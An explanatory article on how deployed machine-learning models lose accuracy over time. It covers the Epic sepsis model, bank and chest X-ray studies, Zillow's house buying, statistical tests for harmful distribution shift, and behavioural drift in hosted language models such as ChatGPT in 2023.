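### What was wrong before the pandemic

The same model had performed poorly in an ordinary year. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, using an alert threshold of 6.

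| | Patient developed sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis. Its AUC, the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Epic's own AUC figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

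Doctors also learned little from most of the 843 correct alerts, since only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospital stays to find one such patient.

The study period ended in October 2019, so COVID-19 can't explain any of this. A more likely cause is the outcome Epic had trained the model to predict. According to Tech Brew (2021), citing the health news site STAT, that outcome was whether doctors would bill for sepsis treatment, and billing doesn't always coincide with the first symptoms. Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the validation and tuning a hospital should do before deployment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, who also co-wrote this study, accepted Epic's calculations and said the disagreement was over how to define sepsis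 and its onset.

A later Michigan evaluation of 77,000 adults found a related fault. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model relied partly on data about treatments that clinicians order when they already suspect sepsis. Such a model can rank patients well over a whole hospital stay and still give little early warning.

Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Such differences can exist on the first day of use, before any drift occurs.

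The 2026 validation by Wong, Currey and colleagues supports the view that the design was at fault. They compared the original model with its 2022 replacement on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new model sent the alerts while the old one ran silently. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had corrected some of the earlier faults in the new model, and each hospital had tuned it on its own past patients. The study can't show which of these changes mattered more. It also can't show whether the old model had deteriorated since 2019, because it defined sepsis differently from the earlier validation.

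Even the new model needs local checks. One hospital system had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another had to set it at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The true accuracy could be lower, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then used to identify sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

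Two other studies trained sepsis models on old hospital records and tested them on later ones, though none of these studies follows one model through many years of use. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to a STAT investigation, built an imitation of Epic's model from the same kinds of input. Over a decade, its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found a milder decline in a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients in 2017 to 2019, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had at first. Both results show that sepsis models can become less accurate over time, but the imitation is weak evidence of how fast Epic's own model declined because its architecture was different.

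### UK banks in August 2020

The evidence from banks is less direct than the evidence from hospitals. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. They think the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and suspended mortgage payments, and note that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

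The 35% represents nine of the 26 banks surveyed. Those 26 held around 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The survey recorded only whether an effect was large or small, and it counted banks rather than models, so a bank with one slightly worse chatbot and a bank with a failing credit model could both be among the nine. Bholat and colleagues say the numbers don't show how the effects might influence a bank's finances.

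It was also too early to judge credit models like the lender's, because five months into the pandemic nobody knew which of the spring's new borrowers would default within a year. Suspended payments could distort even the early signs, since a borrower allowed to skip a payment may not be recorded as having missed it. The other 17 banks may therefore have had affected models without knowing it. The Bank of England concluded that these risks called for more continuous monitoring instead of one-off validation.

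### Chest X-rays and a drift that did little harm

Trillium Health Partners, which runs three hospital sites in Ontario, had the labels that the banks lacked. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken there before and after COVID-19 arrived. A neural network classified each image for 14 kinds of abnormality. The researchers tracked its accuracy and ran three detectors that needed no labels. One compared compressed versions of the images, another compared the network's outputs, and the third combined the two. All three used the maximum mean discrepancy test.

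The combined detector raised an alarm some time after COVID-19 arrived, and it also reacted to the end of the first wave. The network's AUC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, barely changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift and that hospitals should monitor both. The same result could equally support the criticism that the drift detector raised an alarm about a change that did the network little harm. Which reading is right depends on what the hospital wants to learn from the alarm. The stable AUC is reassuring if the hospital wants to know whether the network still finds the 14 abnormalities. But it isn't enough to show that the network is still adequate for the hospital's patients, because a network with no category for a new disease may report an infected lung as normal without any drop in AUC.

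Average scores can also hide a decline in the score for one condition. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual abnormalities changed more.

The label-free detectors also missed some changes. The combined one detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. It detected a 40% increase in male patients when each sample had 4,000 images, but never when each had 500. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, whereas a small one might need months.

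The study is stronger than the sepsis records in one respect, because it measured drift and accuracy on the same stream of real patients. It shows that obvious drift can leave average accuracy intact, but it can't show how often that happens because it covers only one hospital group, one network and one pandemic. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026) cites it as evidence that drift signals and performance can disagree, and asks what a hospital should do when they do. From 2021, statisticians developed tests that check directly for harm.

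### Ageing without a shock

Models can also get worse when nothing dramatic happens. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied this with 32 datasets that contained no abrupt changes in the outcome:

- next-day temperature and humidity in Basel (2 datasets)
- delays to patient examinations at outpatient facilities (4)
- departure delays at US airports (15)
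- next-day closing prices of large US companies' shares (11)

They tried four types of model on each dataset: a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from some time later. The measure was

E_rel = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error when new),

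so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" (2022) reported degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs tested, or about 116. Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, and some stayed accurate on average while their worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network failed after a year while the linear model remained accurate.

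The 91% is the share of combinations in a simulation that showed any degradation, slight or severe, though it is easy to misread as the share of deployed models that fail. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or share prices, which tend to move together. All the models predict numbers rather than classify cases, and nobody retrained them, although many operators would.

Squared error can also exaggerate a model's decline in accuracy. If a share price doubles and the model's forecasts remain 2% off, its squared error quadruples. Random forests and boosted trees also perform poorly when prices rise above the range in their training year, because they can't predict values outside that range.

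A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so it can't rise unless that distribution changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone doesn't explain. But their experiments do support the more practical claim that the changes an operator can see in the data don't predict which model will fail or when, and that two models can respond to the same change in opposite ways. A lender should therefore measure how its own model ages, for instance by training it on data from several years ago and testing it on each month that followed.

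### Zillow's house purchases

Articles on drift often cite Zillow, a US property website that began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It based its offers on forecasts of each house's resale price a few months later. On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It told investors to expect another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

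Drift is a reasonable part of the explanation, since the pandemic had pushed US house prices up very quickly and the rise slowed during 2021. But Zillow had already stopped signing new purchases in October, when it said it lacked the capacity to renovate the houses it had. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Zillow had deliberately offered more than its own algorithm and analysts estimated houses were worth, to buy more of them. Its main rival, Opendoor, kept buying in the same market.

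A buyer in this position can also overpay without any drift. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its valuations are right on average. If 30% of owners accept the high offers and 10% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the houses it buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average.

Working out how much each of these causes contributed to the loss would require the forecast, offer and eventual sale price for each house. Without those figures, the closure of Zillow's home-buying business is evidence that a company can lose a great deal of money by acting on forecasts at scale, but it is weak evidence about drift.

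### Tracing an alarm to its cause

In several of these cases, people saw that something had changed long before they could say why. Finlayson and colleagues offer hospitals a checklist of possible causes in three groups: changes in technology, in the patients or setting, and in people's behaviour. A routine software update may alter what a variable means. Switching to a new set of diagnostic codes may break a model that relies on the old ones. If doctors change when they order standard tests, a model's predictions can shift even though the patients are the same. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that IT staff flag every change upstream of a model, and that clinicians have an easy way to report predictions that look wrong.

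Software can check for some of these causes automatically. Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google described a widely used approach in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). Their system examines a batch of data and proposes a schema, a list of rules about what each input should look like. Engineers review and correct the schema, and the system then checks every new batch against it. For the lender, the rules might be:

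1. Monthly income is a number between 0 and 50,000.
2. The credit bureau returns an answer for at least 99% of applications.
3. The missed-payment field contains only "yes" or "no".
4. The share of applicants with a missed payment is within three percentage points of last month's.

If a client system began sending incomes in cents instead of euros, the first rule would catch many of them. The second would catch the broken bureau feed if it runs before the lender's software fills the gaps with "no missed payment". After that step, every record looks complete and passes the third rule. The data would still fail the fourth rule, because the recorded share drops by almost six points. Google's system uses this kind of limit on the largest change in any value's share, partly because engineers find it easier to set than a significance level and partly to avoid the large-sample problem of significance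 tests.

The first three rules point to an error in the records, but the fourth could also fail because the applicants had changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives an example of the same problem. Recorded visits to a website by younger users drop suddenly, which sets off a drift alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed younger customers' behaviour, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format without telling anyone, an engineer needs to repair the pipeline.

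The alarm looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineer needs information from outside the model, such as error logs, the campaign calendar and records of when each table was last updated. The review found that companies widely use this kind of context, but often in an improvised way, recording the reasons for a monitoring rule only in chat messages or one engineer's notes.

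The lender could investigate the drop in recorded missed payments in the same way. If the drop began within an hour of a software release and affected only applications that passed through one server, a fault is much more likely than a sudden improvement in how reliably borrowers pay. If it began when the lender opened a branch in a wealthier town and appeared only at that branch, the applicants have probably changed.

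A population change and a recording fault can happen at once, which makes diagnosis harder. In the music-streaming experiment described earlier, Leest and colleagues also combined a real fall in users' activity with a failed table join. In this mixed case, ignoring the alarm gave a better estimate of the model's F1 score than either diagnosis alone. The estimate was off by 0.06 when assuming that nothing had changed, by 0.11 when treating every shift as a change in the population, and by 0.36 when treating every shift as a recording fault.

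They propose recording faults where they occur, for example by marking each row that a join failed to match, and then reproducing those faults in old data with known outcomes. They also reweight the old data to match any real change in the population. They then compare the model's performance with and without the reproduced fault to estimate how much a repair would improve performance. In their experiments, separating faults from population changes generally improved the estimates. However, the faults were simulated, and the method can reproduce only faults that an engineer has arranged to record.

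If the lender deleted half of the bureau's answers at random from its old applications, it could estimate the cost of the broken feed on the day somebody noticed the fault instead of a year later. It could do the same for every other broken input and repair the most expensive first.

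## Testing whether a shift makes the model worse, since 2021

A drift alarm can go off after a change that leaves a model as accurate as before, as happened with the chest X-rays in Ontario, and a model can fail without setting off an alarm. Since 2021, researchers have therefore developed tests for harmful shift, a change that raises a model's error or loss above a level set in advance. Some of these tests need labels. The rest do not, but they have a limitation that more data cannot remove.

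### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,160 show a missed payment. Either nothing has changed, or every applicant's risk of default has doubled, as in the earlier concept-drift case. A label-free test is a rule for raising an alarm based only on the applications. Any given set of applications is as likely in one case as in the other, so the test raises an alarm equally often in both. If the lender sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the test will detect the doubled risk only 5% of the time, even with a million applications.

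*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes, and of the new distribution of inputs, is enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). So no method of estimating accuracy from this information works for every kind of shift.

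With the right assumption about the shift, the lender can estimate its losses. If 1,320 of the 10,000 applications show a missed payment, it can expect 196 defaults among the applicants it approves if it assumes covariate shift, a loss of about €1 million, and 400 if it assumes label shift, a loss of about €2 million. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that both assumptions are often unrealistic. For instance, a disease becomes more common during an epidemic, but mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms.

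The lender must also decide what counts as harm. In the training period, it would have refused 960 applicants who went on to repay and approved 200 who defaulted. After every applicant's risk doubles, those figures become 760 and 400. The total is 1,160 wrong decisions in both cases, so accuracy stays at 88.4%, but defaults among approved applicants double and cost another €1 million a month. A test that monitored accuracy would miss this harm even with every label available. The lender should monitor defaults among approved loans, or the money lost on them.

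### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a label-free estimate called average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the model's error rate on old labelled cases that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of those cases below it.
3. Count the share of new cases below that threshold, and use it as the estimate of the new error rate.

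If the document-sorting model gets 5% of old documents wrong, and 5% of all the old documents have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 9% of next month's documents fall below it, the estimated error is 9%. The documents below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since only the totals have to match. Confidence can mean the highest class probability or an entropy-based score, which uses all the class probabilities.

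The researchers compared ATC with several other estimates, mostly on images. The table shows the average gap between each estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network after temperature scaling. "Average confidence" estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence. "Two networks" trains a second network and estimates the error rate as how often the two disagree.

| New data | Average confidence | Two networks | ATC with entropy |
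|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted photographs | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in all five rows, but its estimates were poor when a familiar class contained new kinds of animal or object. An estimate that is off by 18 points is little use for deciding whether to stop a model. The lender faces a similar risk when a new type of borrower fits an existing category on the form.

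Garg and colleagues also found that ATC can fail on a deliberately simple problem with two inputs, one that determines the answer and one that is only correlated with it. ATC estimated accuracy correctly as that correlation weakened, but its estimate was too high when the first input covered a narrower range in the new data.

ATC relies entirely on the model's confidence, so it also fails when confidence stays high as accuracy falls. For example, few of the redesigned bank statements that the reject option failed to catch would have confidence below 0.62, so ATC's accuracy estimate would barely change. ATC also produces only a single estimate, with no guaranteed limit on how often operators who act on it will raise false alarms.

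### Tests based on disagreement

Another approach tests whether the training data determine what the model should predict for new cases. Suppose many different models would fit the lender's old applications equally well. If they also agree on the new applications, the old data probably still constrain the predictions, but where they disagree, the deployed model's predictions are partly arbitrary.

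Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a new classifier to match the correct labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on a small batch of new cases.
2. Remove the new cases on which it succeeds, and train another classifier to contradict the model on the rest. Use up to five classifiers.
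3. Record the share of new cases on which at least one classifier contradicts the model.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of unseen cases from the old data.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than in 95% of the old batches.

The training procedure prioritizes accuracy on the old data. With 50 new cases, contradicting the model on one of them counts 1/51 as much as getting one training case right, so all 50 contradictions together count less than one training case. A second version of Detectron compares the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions on new and old cases.

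Detectron has to train new classifiers for each batch, and it needs the training data to do this. A hospital may not want to keep patients' records on every device that runs the model. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, D3M, that removes both requirements. D3M gives the network a final layer that produces a distribution of possible predictions instead of a single one. The monitor samples many sets of predictions for a batch, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual predictions, and records the highest rate. It repeats this on batches of old data to find the normal range, and raises an alarm when the rate for a new batch is above that range.

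Both groups used three datasets on which models are known to get worse: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and lymph-node images from several hospitals. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm, first for batches of 10 new cases and then for batches of 50.

| Method | Heart disease | New CIFAR photographs | Lymph nodes |
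|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the model's probabilities | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45%, 100% | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% |
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |

The method in the first row, which did best in *Failing Loudly*, usually missed the change with so few cases. Detectron's advantage in small batches could matter to a hospital that sees only a few patients of a certain kind each week.

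D3M's results look somewhat better than they are. Nguyen and colleagues set a false-alarm limit of 10% of batches, but the Detectron figures they print for comparison match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with a 5% limit. Nguyen and colleagues also compare D3M only with the weaker version of Detectron. On the heart-disease data, D3M's results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs for batches of 50. They acknowledge that D3M is noisier than competing methods on small batches.

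All the changes in these three datasets were harmful, so they can't show whether a test avoids raising alarms over harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance dropped clearly, and both D3M and the other methods raised alarms.

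Disagreement measures uncertainty, not error, so it can cause a false alarm even when the model classifies every new case correctly. This can happen when the new cases lie in a region that the training data did not cover, because a flexible learning method can find another classifier that fits the old data but contradicts the model in that region. Under the theory behind D3M, almost any shift likewise counts as harmful for very flexible models.

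The opposite failure occurs when the deployed model is poorly trained. Many equally mediocre models already disagree with it on the old data, so their disagreement on the new data may not stand out. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in this case the chance of detecting harm stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many cases the monitor examines. Their guarantees also assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Neither test could detect the lender's concept drift.

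### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan trained a second model to predict the first model's errors. They argue that this can be easier than predicting the outcome itself, because the second model only has to recognise the groups for which the first one does badly. It also doesn't need to predict the exact size of each error, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

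For example, take a model that values houses, and call an error above €30,000 large. Suppose 11% of old valuations have large errors. The second model flags 10% of houses, of which 8 points really have large errors and 2 points are mistakes. The monitor then works without sale prices:

1. It tracks the share of new houses that the second model flags.
2. It subtracts the 2 points of mistaken flags, assuming that they have not become more common.
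3. It subtracts a margin for sampling error, which remains valid however often the operator checks.
4. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the old 8% by more than another margin and any tolerance the operator allows.

If the share of flagged houses rises to 18%, at least 16% of valuations should now have large errors, before allowing for sampling error. Amoukou and colleagues also tried a stricter version that compares the result with the full 11%. It raised fewer false alarms but missed many more shifts.

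To create shifts, they removed most of one group from the training data of four datasets, then gradually brought that group back. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same test detected using the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

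In a harder test using US census data, the researchers trained a classifier on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, however small, which may partly explain why the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of them.

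The monitor also raised far fewer false alarms than Detectron on health-survey data. With 2,000 new cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The new monitor detected only 40% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. When tested on batches of 100 cases with no shift, Detectron raised an alarm for 1,126 of 1,700 batches (66%). Its calibration should normally keep this rate near 5%, so the calibration data may not have matched the unshifted data in this experiment. The result is evidence that Detectron can be fragile, but it is probably not a fair estimate of its usual false-alarm rate.

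The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption in step 2. Amoukou and colleagues found that it held in only about half of their shifts, though mistaken flags usually rose by less than one percentage point in the rest. A larger violation could occur if the kind of house that the second model flags became common while the first model happened to value such houses accurately. If buyers suddenly pay less for the same houses, the inputs and the flags stay the same, so the monitor does not detect the change.

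### Sequential tests with labels

Labels remove the need to guess what kind of shift has occurred. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the model's error on old labelled cases with its error on new ones as their labels arrive, and raise an alarm only when the rise exceeds a chosen tolerance. Their test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm during monitoring, whereas an ordinary test would exceed its stated false-alarm rate if it were repeated every day.

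A betting game shows how this is possible. Suppose the lender tolerates an error rate of 5% from its document model. It starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the error rate is higher. After each document that a clerk checks, it multiplies its wealth by 2.9 if the model was wrong and by 0.9 if the model was right. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1,

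so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, the lender loses money on average.

The lender raises an alarm when its wealth reaches €20. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with €1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the model's whole life, not 5% a day. Three errors in a row at the start would trigger an alarm, because they would turn €1 into about €24.40 (2.9³).

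If the true error rate is 15%, the logarithm of the lender's wealth grows by an average of

0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9 = 0.070

per document. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm takes roughly 43 documents. But this bet is too aggressive to detect a small rise. At an error rate of 7%, the many small losses outweigh the occasional gains, and at least 74% of the time the lender's wealth never reaches €20. A more cautious bet can detect the rise, although it takes longer to detect a large one.

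| True error rate | Multiply by 2.9 or 0.9 | Multiply by 1.38 or 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 43 documents | about 96 documents |
| 7% | usually no alarm | about 800 documents |

These delays assume that the error rate rises when the game begins. After 1,000 documents at a 5% error rate, the lender's wealth in the first game would typically have shrunk to almost nothing, so a rise to 15% would take about 710 documents to detect instead of 43. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new game before every case and raising an alarm as soon as any game reaches its threshold. With this betting rule, that procedure amounts to a form of CUSUM.

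Restarting replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. With a threshold of €10,000, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 documents apart, or 25 weeks at 400 documents a week. The alarm then comes about 131 documents after a rise to 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another way to detect such changes and reports that the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss rises more.

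Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds instead of a fixed bet, partly because nobody knows the model's original error rate exactly. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the new error rate exceeds an upper bound on the old one plus the tolerance. With 1,000 old labelled cases and half of a 5% false-alarm limit assigned to the upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, puts that bound 4.3 percentage points above the measured old error rate. Bounds that account for how much the errors vary are tighter for an accurate model. If the error rate keeps drifting after the change, the test tracks its average since monitoring began.

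Errors can still rise in one group of cases without showing in the overall error rate, a problem Leest and colleagues list among the difficulties of monitoring. The lender could run a separate game for each of ten document types and raise the threshold to €200. The chance of any false alarm would stay at or below 5%, and detecting an error rate of 15% in one type would take about 76 documents of that type.

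### Conformal test martingales

Unlike the betting test, a conformal test martingale doesn't need a tolerated error rate. It bets that new labelled cases are unlike earlier ones. "Martingale" is the mathematical name for a gambler's wealth in a fair game. For each new case, the monitor calculates a score, such as how little probability the document model gave to the correct type, and ranks it among the earlier scores. If only 3% of earlier documents scored at least as badly, the p-value is 0.03.

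If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a bet that multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p has an average multiplier of 1. Bad scores give low p-values, and a p-value of 0.03 multiplies wealth by 1.47, so wealth grows if bad scores become common. The limit on false alarms works as before, but Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test can react to any change in the data, even a harmless one.

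*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, introduced a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. Suppose the share of the lender's applicants with a missed payment rises from 11.6% to 13.2%. The monitor gives each earlier applicant with a missed payment a weight of 13.2/11.6, or about 1.14, and every other earlier applicant a weight of about 0.98. It then ranks new cases against this reweighted history. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the p-values are again spread evenly and wealth does not grow. If applicants of the same kind now default more often, small p-values keep appearing and the monitor raises an alarm.

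Reweighting the old data cannot help when it contains no cases like the new ones. The lender can't reweight its history to represent applicants from a country where it has never lent. *WATCH* treats this as an extreme covariate shift, which also triggers an alarm, and tries to distinguish it from concept drift. The distinction is useful because the lender might respond to an extreme covariate shift by refusing to score the unfamiliar applicants, but might need a new model after concept drift.

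The method therefore defines harm partly by what reweighting can correct. A mild shift towards cases that the model often gets wrong could raise its average error without triggering an alarm. Poorly estimated weights could also make a harmless shift look harmful. Like the betting test, the method needs true outcomes, which arrive a year late for the lender's default model.

### Labelling a random sample

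In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should use tests with explicit limits on their error rates, stated assumptions and reproducible results. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment. A hospital may still monitor a tool that has no such plan, but nobody can check in advance whether that monitoring would detect a failure.

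By their standard, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test qualifies, but ATC does not because it has no limit on false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor qualifies only while its assumption about mistaken flags holds.

Hospitals have few labels, and the ones they have may be misleading. As with the Epic sepsis model, an alert can prompt the tests that later identify a case, so the labels depend partly on the model the hospital is evaluating.

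Dolin and colleagues call for tests that need few labels. A hospital could get suitable labels by having specialists review a small random sample of patients, both flagged and unflagged. With ten reviews a day and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the betting test would detect an error rate of 15% in less than a week. With the more cautious bet, it would take about 80 days to detect a rise to 7%. Random sampling removes the bias in who gets a label, but it can't show what would have happened to a patient if an alert hadn't led to treatment.

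A random sample would cost the lender much more than having clerks check a random sample of documents, because the lender would need to approve some applicants it now refuses. If it approved a random 100 of those with a missed payment, it could expect about 17 defaults, which would cost about €86,000 before any interest from the other 83.

A few labels can also correct a label-free estimate. Suppose a second model predicts an average error rate of 6% for a month's documents. Clerks check a random 200 of them and find that 8% are wrong, where the second model predicted 5% for those same documents. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The random sample corrects the average bias in the predictions even when they are bad, and if they are good, the corrected estimate varies less than one based on the 200 checks alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring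 of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of correction to monitoring.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent methods, including *WATCH*, D3M and the monitor by Amoukou and colleagues, because none of them connects an alarm to a procedure for responding to it. Such a procedure is fairly easy to write for the betting test. The lender could double the number of documents its clerks check when the test's wealth reaches €5. The wealth has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching that level while the error rate stays at or below 5%. At €20, the clerks could take over the sorting.

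## Drift in hosted language models, since 2023

Suppose the lender adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their loans. Its software sends each question to a language model run by a supplier, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The supplier can change the model at any time, so the assistant's answers can change even if customers ask the same questions as last month and the correct answers are still the same. Researchers often call this behavioural drift. It differs from data drift and concept drift because P(X) and P(Y|X) both stay the same.

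Drift in hosted language models is hard to monitor. Questions arrive as free text, so there are no fixed fields, such as missed payments, to track. The same question can also get different answers, because the model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that even the underlying probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests the server is processing.

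Correct answers to check the model's output against are also scarce. The lender eventually learns who defaulted, but it may never learn whether the assistant explained a repayment fee correctly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It lists barriers including a lack of good reference answers, rapid releases by suppliers and the absence of trusted monitoring standards.

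### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

| Task (number of questions) | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000), correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
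| Counting "happy numbers", a maths puzzle (500), correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100), answered | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506), answered | 97.6% to 23.4% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
| Questions needing several facts (7,405), exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
| Writing code (50), runs as written | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical exam (340), correct | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
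| Visual puzzles (467), exact match | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |

Some of the drops in the table are not failures. One of the sensitive questions asked for ways to make money while breaking the law, and OpenAI presumably wanted the model to refuse. GPT-4's drop on the medical exam is small enough to be due to chance.

The prime-number result got the most attention. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical article, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, although neither can tell the two apart. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly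 always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

A later version of the study included 500 composite numbers as well.

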